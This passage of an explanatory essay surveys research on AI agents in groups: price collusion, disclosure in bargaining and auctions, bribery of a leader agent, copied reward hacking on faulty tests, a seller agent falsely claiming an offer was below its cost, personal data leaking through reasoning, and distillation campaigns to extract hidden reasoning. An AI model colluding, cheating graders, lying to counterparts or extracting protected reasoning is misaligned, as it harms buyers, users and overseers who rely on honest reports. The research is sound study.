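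*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that pairs of identical agents that took future profits into account raised prices by 22% when they ran on DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% when they ran on GPT-5-mini. Agents that considered only immediate profits did not keep prices up. Agents do not have to be alike to collude, since pairing a large model with a small one did not reliably prevent collusion. The larger one could set a high price and the smaller one could follow it. When the researchers told agents that took future profits into account to avoid collusion, without explaining how, prices fell by 29% instead of rising. But each agent's owner would have to include that instruction, and owners profit from leaving it out.

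Another experiment, *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026), finds that agents learn to charge more when they keep dealing with the same partner. Marketplace operators choose which agents are matched, so they could reduce this effect without the sellers' help.

The agents in these markets may know very little about one another's intentions. In *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), four agents see everyone's prices for the last 20 periods but cannot communicate. Each also writes itself a private plan for the next period, in at most 40 words. If those plans were published, each seller could see in advance whether its rivals meant to hold or cut their prices. If the plans were reliable, prices would probably rise, for the same reason as in Denmark.

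### Would less information help?

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) recommends that platforms give pricing algorithms time-averaged prices instead of rivals' current prices. In its simulations, algorithms that updated their prices at different times colluded less, provided they could not respond to one another's current price. The Danish case suggests this may not be enough, because prices there rose even though the authority published monthly averages three months late. But those figures identified each firm, and an average across all firms would make it harder to tell which firm had cut its price.

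Another idea is to limit how much of their past dealings agents can see, but evidence from the repeated prisoner's dilemma suggests that this could backfire. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round, but only 25% of the time when it could see 80. Several other models cooperated almost every time, however much history they saw. If pricing agents behaved the same way, a shorter memory would make some of them collude more and have no effect on others. The result is a reason to be cautious about limiting memory, but it doesn't predict how pricing agents would behave, because these models were playing without written reasoning and were not setting prices.

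Colluding firms sometimes profit most when they have only partial information about the market. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, study a shared pricing service that knows more about the market than its clients do. The service maximises the clients' joint profit by telling them the exact state of the market when it is below a cutoff, and otherwise telling them only that it is above the cutoff. When the unknown is demand, this probably helps hold the cartel together because firms are most tempted to undercut one another in a boom, and are less tempted when they do not know how big the boom is.

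So regulators cannot prevent collusion just by reducing the amount of information. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) proposes a more useful approach of separating the information a firm needs to set its own price well from the information that predictably helps firms coordinate. In the bicycle market, a seller needs to know what buyers will pay for an old folding bike, but not how another seller's agent would respond to a price cut.

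### Regulators need to see the rules too

Secrecy also makes collusion harder to catch. An authority that sees only prices may not be able to tell collusion from high costs. An investigator with access to the algorithm could simulate a price cut and see how the other side responds. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) points out that how much an authority can see depends on regulation, and that more access means less confidentiality for firms.

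Even then, it may be unclear what should count as an offence. A rule that matches every price cut might look like keen competition, but two such rules keep prices high in Lamba and Zhuk's model. Computer scientist Aaron Roth, whose work Quanta Magazine describes, says that "it's hard to figure out what to rule out". The law has also tended to let human firms keep prices high if they do so without an agreement. According to *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), the law tolerates this because it assumes such coordination is difficult and unstable, which may not be true of AI agents. The paper also considers the objection that experiments overstate the danger, especially for markets with many firms or rapidly changing conditions.

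None of this requires showing the rules to competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* lists proposals that include testing hubs, where an authority would run algorithms to see whether they collude. An authority could do this in private. After publishing its last figures, the Danish authority similarly went on collecting price data from the two largest concrete firms without releasing them. But when records are confidential, outsiders have to rely on the authority's conclusions. Albaek and colleagues could study the rise in concrete prices because the authority had published the prices.

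## Do groups of AI agents do better when more is disclosed to them?

When AI agents acting as sellers collude, disclosure helps them at their customers' expense. Disclosure can also leave agents worse off, even though extra information can never harm an ideal decision-maker acting alone.

Suppose a buyer can have a bike for $65. The bike is worth $80 if the frame is sound and $40 if it is cracked, and the two are equally likely. On average it is worth $60, so the buyer declines and gains nothing. With a free mechanic's report, the buyer purchases the bike only if it is sound, and gains $15 half the time, or $7.50 on average. If the report is useless, the buyer can ignore it and do as before. The statistician David Blackwell made this argument general in the 1950s. If s is the information and u(a) is the payoff from action a, then

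average over s of [the highest expected u(a) given s] ≥ the highest expected u(a) without s.

The left side picks the best action for each possible report, and the right side has to pick one action for all of them.

Information can harm a member of a group who ignores it, because the others can still act on it. Suppose two neighbours each own a $100 bike and know that a thief will take one of the two tonight, with equal odds. If both dislike risk, they will agree to share the loss, so each is sure to have $50 left. But if someone announces whose bike the thief will take, too late for anyone to prevent the theft, the owner of the safe bike will refuse to share. Both neighbours would have voted against the announcement beforehand. The economist Jack Hirshleifer therefore distinguished the private value of information, which is its worth to one person who has it, from its social value, which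 is its worth to everyone together.

Theory alone can't settle whether disclosure helps or hurts groups of language-model agents, because these agents are not ideal decision-makers. Three experiments from November 2026 tested its effect.

### Finding a good trade and taking more of it

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had ten language models play three economic games and varied what the agents knew about each other. In the main tests, copies of one model played every role, each instructed to maximise its own gain.

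In the trading game, two agents exchange units of two resources, X and Y, over up to eight messages. Each agent holds plenty of the resource that the other prefers, and both can see who holds what. An agent's gain is how much it values what it receives minus how much it values what it gives away. At the lowest level of disclosure, each agent knows what the resources are worth to itself but not to the other. At the middle level, each also knows which resource the other prefers. At the highest level, each knows exactly how much the other values a unit of X and a unit of Y. Each model played 90 markets at every level.

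The researchers chose one market to show how disclosing exact values can do harm. Two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only their own values swapped one X for one Y. When they knew each other's preferences, they swapped two X for two Y, the best possible result. When they knew each other's exact values, agent A gave one X and got two Y. The table works through these trades assuming that A values an X at 20 and a Y at 80, and B the reverse, one of the combinations in the study.

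| Trade | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One X for one Y | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Two X for two Y | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| One X for two Y | 140 | 40 | 180 |

An agent that knows only the other's preference can be sure that an even swap suits both, but it cannot tell how uneven a swap the other would accept. If A knows B's exact values, it can calculate that B still gains 40 from the lopsided trade and will probably agree to it. Compared with the even swap, that trade leaves A 20 better off and B 80 worse off. The same information can help an agent find trades that create gains, which Erdogan and colleagues call value discovery, and secure a larger share of those gains, which they call value capture.

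Which effect was larger depended on the model. Showing agents each other's exact values instead of just their preferences lowered GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 97.7% of the maximum to 90.8%, and GPT-5.1's from 97.2% to 88.4%. It raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 68.9% to 79.0%. The two models whose gains fell had little room to improve when agents saw only preferences, while the other two had been missing more than a quarter of the available gains.

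The researchers also counted counteroffers that raised the proposer's gain but lowered the total gain. In markets where agent B had more opportunity to make them, GPT-6 Sol's agents averaged 1.50 per negotiation with exact values, up from 0.63. B's gain rose by 11.1% of the maximum total, and A's fell by 22.5%. GPT-6 Luna's agents also made more of these counteroffers but still achieved higher totals, so the losses from greedier bargaining do not always outweigh the benefits of finding better deals.

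Disclosure helps more when good trades are hard to find. With ten resources instead of two, disclosing exact values raised total gains for nine of the ten models and left GPT-6 Sol's nearly unchanged. GPT-5.1, which had done worse with disclosure in the simpler game, rose from 63.8% to 80.4%. Conversation can partly substitute for disclosure. Lengthening the negotiation from two messages to twelve raised GPT-5.1's result by 30.6 percentage points when agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything.

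The second game is a negotiation over a single item, like the bicycle sale. Any deal creates the same total gain, so the researchers scored how evenly the agents split it. If the seller's limit is c, the buyer's limit is v and the price is p, the score is

4(v − p)(p − c) / (v − c)².

An even split scores 1, and no deal scores 0. With limits of $45 and $80, the bicycle's $65 price scores 0.98, and a price of $79 would score 0.11.

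With four messages, GPT-5.1's agents reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only that some price would suit both, and 93.3% of the time when they knew both agents' price limits. But the average score of their deals fell from 0.84 to 0.24. Much of the gain from a deal went to whichever agent went first. With two messages, the first agent makes an offer that the second can only accept or refuse. GPT-5.1's sellers, knowing both limits, took 97.3% of the gain when they went first and 0.4% when they went second. Even when only one agent knew both limits, it could get the worse deal if it went second, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues' similar result may not be due to chance. Longer conversations made the splits more even for most models. With six messages, full disclosure improved the overall score for seven of the ten models.

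Disclosure did the most harm in the third game, an auction with three buyers and three sellers. They all name their prices simultaneously and cannot revise them. The auctioneer pairs the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and a pair trades only if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. Claude Opus 5.5's agents achieved 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but 64.1% when they knew the exact figures. Grok 4.7's agents fell from 97.4% to 62.1%. Nine of the ten models did worse with full disclosure.

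The auction still paired the right buyers and sellers, but the buyers' bids no longer reached the sellers' asking prices. Suppose an item costs the seller 20 and is worth 80 to the buyer. If the seller asks 30 and the buyer bids 70, they trade at 50. If each knows the other's figure and tries to take most of the gain, the seller might ask 70 while the buyer bids 30, and they lose a combined gain of 60. Consistent with this, disclosure reduced the number of trades for nine models in markets where even the smallest gain from a worthwhile trade was large. Where that gain was small, several models completed more trades with disclosure than without it.

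The problem persisted when the researchers paired different models. All six pairings did worse in auctions under full disclosure, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

The instructions probably encouraged the agents to seek a larger share for themselves. The trading prompt told them to work out the other side's gain whenever they had exact values, and to look for the best deal for themselves that the other side would accept. Owners who send agents to bargain for them would likely want the same, but a team with a common goal would not. In a smaller test, the researchers gave the information to a mediator, a third copy of the model told to maximise the two sides' total gain. With exact values, its proposals came close to the best possible result. Because the mediator also had a different goal from the agents, the improvement does not come only from changing who reads the values.

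### Bribes in full view

Erdogan and colleagues' agents learned one another's values before acting. A group could instead publish its members' past actions, in the hope that they will behave better when others can see. *When Transparency Backfires* (Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) tested this in 4,320 games, using a version of a bribery game that Muthukrishna and colleagues used with people in 2017. In the 2017 game, a leader who accepted a player's bribe could not also punish that player. Baltaji and Varshney let the leader do both, so any leniency was the leader's choice.

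Five agents play 15 rounds, and one of them is the leader throughout. In each round, everyone receives 10 points and decides how many to put into a common pool. Members can also offer points to the leader, with a private note attached. The leader accepts or rejects each offer and can fine anyone. A player's payoff for the round is

10 − own contribution + ρ × (everyone's contributions) − payments made + payments received − fine.

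The return ρ was 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Without the payments and fines, this is the public goods game again. At a return of 0.5, each player gets 25 if everyone contributes 10, but a lone free rider gets 30, so a fine of more than 5 leaves the free rider worse off than contributing would.

Bribes can undo this. When GPT-5.6 Luna played every role and the leader's only goal was its own earnings, free riders paid an average fine of 7.7 points if they offered the leader nothing and 1.8 if they made an offer. With those fines and a bribe of 1 point, the lone free rider above would get 22.3 points by offering nothing and 27.2 by bribing. It would get 25 by contributing, so free riding would leave it better off only if it bribed the leader.

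In this experiment, disclosure let all members see everyone's past contributions, all offers to the leader, which offers the leader had accepted, and all fines. The notes stayed private. Some games also included a planted briber that never contributed and offered the leader 1 point every round. The table shows how disclosure changed the group's total earnings. An asterisk marks changes too small to distinguish from chance.

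| Model | Leader's goal | No planted briber | Planted briber |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own earnings | −7.3% | −15.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Own and group earnings | −1.5%* | −12.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Group earnings first | −2.0%* | −3.5%* |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own earnings | +3.7%* | −4.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Own and group earnings | +0.8%* | −6.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Group earnings first | +9.1% | −8.6% |

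Payments between players cancel out in these totals, so disclosure could lower the totals only through smaller contributions or larger fines. In GPT-5.6 Luna's groups with self-interested leaders and no planted briber, fines fell by 64.2%, but a 22% fall in contributions outweighed that gain. Bribe offers to the leader quadrupled. Members whose offers went unpunished continued bribing and free riding 94% of the time, compared with 74.8% without disclosure. They seem to have learned from the public record that bribery worked.

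Claude Haiku 5.5's agents hardly ever offered bribes. In its groups whose leaders put group earnings first, disclosure raised members' contributions by 44.2% and earnings by 9.1%. With the planted briber added, disclosure lowered earnings by 8.6%, even though other members did not start bribing. Baltaji and Varshney suggest that seeing someone free ride was enough to discourage the other members, even when the leader punished it.

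They also calculated how much of the harm came from the other players' reactions. When one member stops contributing c, average earnings fall by (ρ − 1/5)c per round, because everyone loses ρc while the free rider keeps c. In GPT-5.6 Luna's groups with self-interested leaders, the drop in earnings caused by the planted briber exceeded this direct loss by 2.3 percentage points without disclosure and by 12.1 points with it.

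In games where nobody could pay the leader, GPT-5.6 Luna's groups earned slightly more with disclosure than without. Under self-interested leaders, for example, they earned 98.4 points a round with disclosure and 92.5 without. The paper does not list this among its comparisons, and the difference may be due to chance. Still, it suggests that a public record may do little harm until it contains something discouraging.

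The members could not vote the leader out or report it to anyone, so their main options for responding to what they learned were to contribute less or to start bribing too. A human auditor with the same record could replace the leader. The experiment is therefore much better evidence about showing misconduct to an agent's peers than about showing it to an overseer. It also disclosed contributions, bribes and fines together, so it can't show which disclosure caused the harm.

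### Copying a cheat from shared work

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), agents worked on programming problems, mostly alongside teammates, with no bribes to offer and no rival interests. The disclosure was a shared file with each teammate's latest code. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting flaws in the grading. Vaid tempted the agents to do this by using problems with one faulty test, which correct code always fails. The instructions told agents not to write code just to pass that test, and to report any task they could not complete.

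Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them on GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% of those who saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

Agents that see another agent's accepted cheat learn a method that works and get a sign that the system allows it. When Vaid added a label saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Agents often cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, for example "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Vaid treats the experiments with labels as better evidence than these statements, since written reasoning can leave out the real cause.

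But the method spread even without approval. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The rejected code stayed in the shared file, and 59 of the 172 agents who then saw it cheated anyway. Rejecting a cheat but leaving it visible is therefore a poor way to stop it from spreading. Removing it from the file might work better, but Vaid did not test this.

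Other disclosures reduced the cheating. When an unlabelled record showed one of six teammates cheating, 61 of 80 agents cheated. That fell to 12 of 80 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule, and to 2 after two warnings. A warning reduced cheating much less if it came after the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In a separate comparison, 82% of agents warned at that point still cheated, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

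Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate after three rounds at 12% instead of 30%. On a second problem, though, cheating did not spread to any of the 3,055 agents.

Susceptibility also varied by model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. The design could hardly have shown a benefit from sharing work, because no honest solution could pass and the only successful code an agent could copy was a cheat. On ordinary problems, the same shared file would also spread good solutions.

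However, the conditions are plausible. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also had impossible tasks, a rule they expected a scorer to enforce, and a place to read what the others had tried.

### What if agents read each other's reasoning?

Erdogan and colleagues disclosed values, Baltaji and Varshney disclosed past actions, and Vaid disclosed finished work. None of these three experiments showed agents one another's reasoning traces. Experiments with current models that change only whether agents can read each other's private reasoning seem to be rare or nonexistent.

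*Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) comes fairly close to testing this question. The study ran 2,000 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o, an older model, then repeated the scenarios with 290 people in place of one copy. In some conversations, the partner occasionally saw the AI agent's internal reasoning, but the agent did not see the partner's.

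In two of the scenarios, the agent was a hiring manager negotiating salary and start date with a job candidate. In the first, every point one side won came at the other's expense. In the second, the candidate cared less about the start date, so both sides could gain by trading one issue against the other. With human candidates, showing the reasoning lowered the points scored in the first scenario and raised them in the second. This fits the distinction between discovery and capture, since the first scenario had no better trade to discover. In both scenarios, people who saw the reasoning rated the agent as less truthful.

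The simulations predicted the results with people poorly. In a scenario where a sales agent had a reason to hide a product's drawbacks, showing the agent's reasoning lowered truthfulness and the partner's knowledge gain in the simulations but raised both with people, as judged by an AI rater. Each scenario had only 58 human participants across five versions of the agent, and only one version hid its reasoning, so each comparison probably depends on about a dozen people who did not see the reasoning. The statistical method also does not test individual effects for significance.

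*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) includes three games, one of them a public goods game, in which each player saw the other's choice and its reasons after every round. The study compares different pairs of models but does not compare shared reasoning with hidden reasoning, so it does not show what effect the sharing had.

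More evidence comes from debates, where agents share a goal and read each other's arguments. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports an especially bad case, in which copies of the small model Ministral-3-8B got 20.7% of a set of hard arithmetic problems right after debating. A single copy answering once got 24.7%, and copies that revised their own answers without seeing anyone else's got 48.3%. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, similarly found that models often abandoned right answers for wrong ones after reading a peer's reasoning, even in groups where stronger models outnumbered weaker ones.

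Reading arguments can help agents that judge them well. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that responded to the merits of an argument corrected over 90% of their errors, while the others mostly corrected fewer than 55%. Weaker models were worse at telling good arguments from bad. But *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026) points out that much of the reported benefit of debate may come from collecting several independent answers and taking a majority vote, rather than from sharing reasoning.

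These debaters wrote their arguments for the others to read and had nothing to hide, but disclosure can hurt an agent that has a secret. In *MINDGAMES* (2026), a contest between AI agents in games of strategy and bluffing, some agents playing Secret Mafia accidentally included their reasoning in their public moves and revealed their hidden roles. Several teams fixed this by having software pass on only the public part. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) found that public messages helped agents sustain cooperation even though their reasoning stayed private.

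Shared reasoning might have prevented a failed sale in Erdogan and colleagues' experiment. A seller running on Claude Sonnet 5 had an item that cost it 22.4, and a buyer running on GPT-5.1 valued the item at 26.6. The buyer offered 25. In a private note, the seller calculated that accepting would earn it a profit of 2.6 but decided to push for more. It told the buyer that 25 was below its cost. The buyer then concluded in its own note that the seller's cost was "likely somewhat above 25" and offered 26. The seller refused that too, and both ended up with nothing.

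If the buyer had seen the seller's note, it would have known that the claim was false. Disclosure might well have saved the deal, because in markets with similarly small gains, knowing both limits raised this pair of models' average score by 59.9 points out of 100. In markets with large gains, knowing both limits lowered their score by 25.4 points, so a note that reveals the seller's cost could do harm there.

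Agents' notes can also mislead readers about what the agents will do. In 13 negotiations, Claude Sonnet 5 agents tried to accept deals that would have lost them money, and in 11 of these the agent had recommended refusing in its note. One buyer that valued an item at 41.4 accepted a price of 55, even though its note ended with "reject instead".

Researchers could test the effect of sharing reasoning fairly easily. *What Do Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a way to remove either the reasoning or the answer from a message before a peer reads it. The method needs some care, since the paper's own example removes the answer of $90 but leaves the sum that produces it. Erdogan and colleagues' bargaining agents already write a note with each move, so a researcher could pass these notes to the other side in half of the negotiations and compare the deals. The agents would have to know in advance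 that their notes would be shared, because an agent that expects its opponent to read its notes may stop writing down its limit.

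## What can an adversary do with published reasoning?

The private notes that might have saved the sale between the Claude and GPT agents would also help anyone trying to exploit those agents. A hostile reader could use published reasoning to predict what an agent will do, find secrets, train a rival model, or work out which agent in a group to deceive. The evidence for these risks is uneven. Companies have reported large-scale attempts to copy their models' reasoning, but the evidence that published reasoning helps adversaries predict an agent's actions is mostly theoretical.

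### Guarding two storerooms

Suppose a bicycle shop has two storerooms, one with $6,000 of stock and one with $3,000, and an AI agent can guard only one of them each night. A thief who enters a room takes everything if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded.

If the agent always guards the first room and the thief knows it, the shop loses 3. If it always guards the second, the shop loses 6. The agent can do better by choosing at random. If it guards the first room with probability p, the thief can expect to take 6(1 − p) from the first room or 3p from the second. The agent wants the larger of these to be as small as possible, which happens when they are equal:

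6(1 − p) = 3p, so p = 2/3.

The thief then expects 2 from either room, so the shop could publish this rule and its expected loss would still be 2. A different, secret rule might do better against a thief who guesses wrong, but it would do worse against one who guesses right.

Now suppose the agent publishes its reasoning trace live, including the result of each night's draw. Two nights out of three, the thief reads that the agent is guarding the first room and takes 3 from the second. On the other night, the thief takes 6 from the first. The expected loss is

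(2/3) × 3 + (1/3) × 6 = 4,

twice what it was. If the shop can't stop the leak, it should give up on randomising and guard the first room every night, for a loss of 3. So it may be safe to publish a randomised rule even when it isn't safe to publish the live reasoning. By the next morning the trace is harmless, provided that each draw is independent of the last. The agent would need a proper random number generator, because a long published record would expose any habit in its choices.

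Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2015), in *Security Games with Information Leakage*, give an example in which only part of a random guard assignment leaks. A defender has two guards for four targets. The defender scores 1 for an attack on target 1 or 2 if it is guarded and −2 if it is not. For targets 3 and 4, the scores are 2 and −1. Without a leak, the defender can average 0 by guarding targets 1 and 2 two thirds of the time each, and targets 3 and 4 one third of the time each.

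The simplest way to do this is to guard targets 1 and 2 together on some days and 3 and 4 together on the others. But an attacker who can see whether target 1 has a guard then knows where both guards are, and the defender's average falls to −4/3. A defender who expects this leak can keep one guard at target 1 permanently and send the other to target 2 on five days in nine and to targets 3 and 4 on two days in nine each. The attacker then sees a guard at target 1 every day and learns nothing from it. The defender's average is −1/3, so this avoids most of the damage. But Xu and colleagues prove that a key step in finding the best rule is computationally hard in general, so a defender with many targets might have to settle for an approximation.

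### When it pays to be watched

Publishing a rule can also help the defender. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy, and a follower sees it before responding. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, give this example, with the leader's payoff first:

| | Follower plays c | Follower plays d |
|---|---|---|
| Leader plays a | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader plays b | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

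If both move at once, the leader plays a, which earns it 1 more than b whatever the follower does. The follower's best reply is c, so the leader gets 1. Suppose instead that the leader publicly commits to tossing a coin between a and b. The follower then expects 0.5 from either reply. If the leader favours b very slightly, d becomes the better reply, and the leader averages about 2.5. The leader gains by sometimes playing b, which would be a mistake if the follower could not see the commitment.

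Police at Los Angeles International Airport have used a game-theoretic program to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals have used one to assign marshals to flights. Both programs assume that attackers will study the random pattern before they strike. Conitzer (2016) notes in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* that a defender is usually thought able to commit to such a pattern because it can build a reputation for following it. Publishing an AI agent's rule might let the agent commit sooner, if outsiders could check that it follows the rule.

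A defender may not know whether an attacker is watching. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that in many security games the defender can use the same rule either way, because the best rule to commit to publicly is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker sees nothing. The result can fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once, which would be easy for someone with many agents.

### Gaming published criteria

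A thief gains exactly what the shop loses, but many people who study a rule only want to satisfy it. Strategic classification studies people who change how they appear to get a favourable decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts with the finding that children from homes with more books do better at school. If a school published this as an admission criterion, applicants' families would soon buy books they didn't read.

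In their model, the school publishes a rule first. Each family then changes its profile if the benefit of admission exceeds the cost of the change. Suppose admission is worth $200 to a family, books cost $5 each, and the school wants the children who grew up with at least 100 books. A family will buy up to 39 books, since 40 would cost the full $200. If the school publishes a threshold of 100, families that started with at least 61 books will get in. If it publishes 139, only those that started with at least 100 will get in. The school then makes the right decisions even though everyone knows the rule, but a family that deserved a place may have to spend $195 on books just to qualify.

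The same thing could happen to an agent that screens sellers for a marketplace. If its published reasoning shows that it trusts sellers who post lots of photos, dishonest sellers will do the same. A long record of buyers who kept their bikes would be much harder to fake. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that serious gaming is usually possible only when the criteria are weak stand-ins for what the decision-maker cares about. It adds that people who warn about gaming rarely explain why the harm would outweigh the benefits of disclosure.

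Hardt and colleagues also argue that secrecy "is not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often infer them from past decisions. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) similarly argues that people who can't see a rule will try to learn it and game it anyway. (The agents that read the public paper on ExploitGym went further and tried to fool a scorer that OpenAI was not using.)

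Hiding a rule can make decisions worse. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) model applicants who see only past rules and respond to a weighted average of them. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the decision-maker's mistakes by k or by 1/(1 − γ), depending on the setting, where k is the largest number of different profiles that people can disguise as the same one, and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly applicants forget old rules. With γ = 0.9, the second factor is 10. Applicants who misjudge the rule may change their profiles even when this can't help them, which makes their original profiles harder to infer. The result doesn't cover total secrecy, because these applicants can see all the old rules.

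Randomising can help here too. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) finds that a fully disclosed random mix of rules can discourage gaming, though it may treat two identical applicants differently. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that revealing the random draws themselves can also help, which is the opposite of the conclusion from the storeroom example. The results differ because an applicant and a decision-maker share some interests, since both want a good applicant to get in, while a thief and a shop share none. An agent's operator therefore needs to know which kind of reader to expect before deciding whether to publish live reasoning.

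### Secrets in transcripts

An agent's transcript contains whatever its owner told it. The bicycle buyer's transcript would include the $80 limit, and probably an address and payment details. An agent may keep this information out of its messages but still write it in its reasoning.

*Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (2026) tested whether models reveal protected records about third parties in their reasoning. In the four model families that could reason before answering, between 3% and 49% of complete replies contained protected information in the reasoning but not in the answer. When Qwen3 8B reasoned first, the share of its answers that leaked fell from 55% to 42%. But 65% of its replies leaked in either the answer or the reasoning, so someone who checked only the answers would wrongly think reasoning had made the model safer. Olmo 3.1 32B Think rarely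 leaked protected records in its answers, but half of its replies exposed them when the reasoning was included.

Some questions in this study were meant to provoke leaks, so ordinary transcripts would probably contain fewer. Even so, a smaller Olmo model reproduced protected records in up to 32% of its replies to questions unrelated to personal data. The rate depends heavily on the model, and the larger of two Gemma 4 models exposed records in only 3% of replies. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference, so a publisher can't rely on instructions and has to check the text.

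Private information is harder to protect in groups of agents. In the two-agent scenarios in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), both agents are entitled to the information they share, so it can't reach the wrong agent. Every larger group in the study includes agents that should not receive it, although leakage does not rise steadily with the number of agents. Publishing a group's whole transcript lets the public read everything the agents told one another. For example, the owner of a buyer agent may be happy to publish a transcript that also contains the seller's address.

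In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (August 2026), researchers recovered 367 pieces of personal data and 182 login credentials from reasoning that developers had published in a supposedly unreadable form. Reasoning that is unreadable when published may become readable later, when copies can no longer be recalled. People can change a leaked password but not their medical history. Deleting personal details before publication is therefore safer than scrambling them.

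Redaction works best for information with a recognisable format. Software can search for card numbers and email addresses, but it may miss a remark that the buyer needs a bike because he has lost his driving licence. Redaction can also remove evidence. If someone deletes the buyer's $80 limit, readers can no longer tell that the buyer's claim to have little money was misleading. The privacy risk mainly concerns records of agents working for real people, because experiments with invented owners contain nobody's secrets.

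### Copying a model through its reasoning

Developers withhold most of their models' reasoning, partly to stop competitors from using it for distillation, and some competitors have tried hard to get it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign in which over 100,000 prompts were used to try to make Google's Gemini model reveal its full reasoning. Google says it detected the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning.

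Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax generated over 13 million of these, mostly aimed at coding and tool use. DeepSeek generated only about 150,000, but some of its prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. According to Just Security, a publication on law and national security, OpenAI told a congressional committee in the month Anthropic's paper came out that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions.

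The US government has since made similar accusations. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory and listed the extraction of reasoning among the companies' tactics. Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort, begun in early July, to obtain its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI linked part of this effort to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the company offered no hard evidence for the link.

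Most of these accounts come from companies that say they are the victims, and Anthropic uses its own account to argue for restrictions on chip exports. The number of exchanges shows how hard the copiers tried, but not how much they gained. Experiments give a better idea of how much reasoning helps a copier.

In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) trained two small "student" models on the output of DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning is public. They tested the students on competition mathematics (MATH500), science and mathematics problems (JEEBench) and programming (LiveCodeBench). The table shows the percentage of problems each student got right.

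| Student and test | Before training | Answers only | Full traces | Reconstructed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 71.2 | 61.0 | 72.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen, JEEBench | 28.3 | 21.6 | 43.7 | 36.3 |
| Qwen, LiveCodeBench | 28.9 | 25.4 | 33.2 | 30.9 |
| Llama, MATH500 | 42.1 | 44.0 | 59.6 | 50.2 |
| Llama, JEEBench | 16.6 | 17.2 | 23.8 | 24.2 |
| Llama, LiveCodeBench | 13.1 | 9.6 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

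Students trained on full traces outscored those trained on answers alone in every row, sometimes by a wide margin. But part of the gap is because training on answers made the Qwen student worse. On MATH500, its score with traces was 11.2 points higher than with answers, but only 1 point higher than before any training. Its 15.4-point gain on JEEBench is much stronger evidence that traces help copiers. The Llama student got worse at programming whatever it trained on.

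The students in the last column trained on reasoning that another model invented to fit DeepSeek-R1's answers and short summaries. They still got a good part of the benefit of training on the real traces, so withholding traces makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. *TraceForge* (2026) has since applied a similar method to the answers of much newer models, including Claude Fable 5.

Real traces don't always help, either. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) compared training on answers with training on unedited traces and found that the better method depended on the test. It points out that a student model may struggle to learn from a detailed derivation in an unsuitable form.

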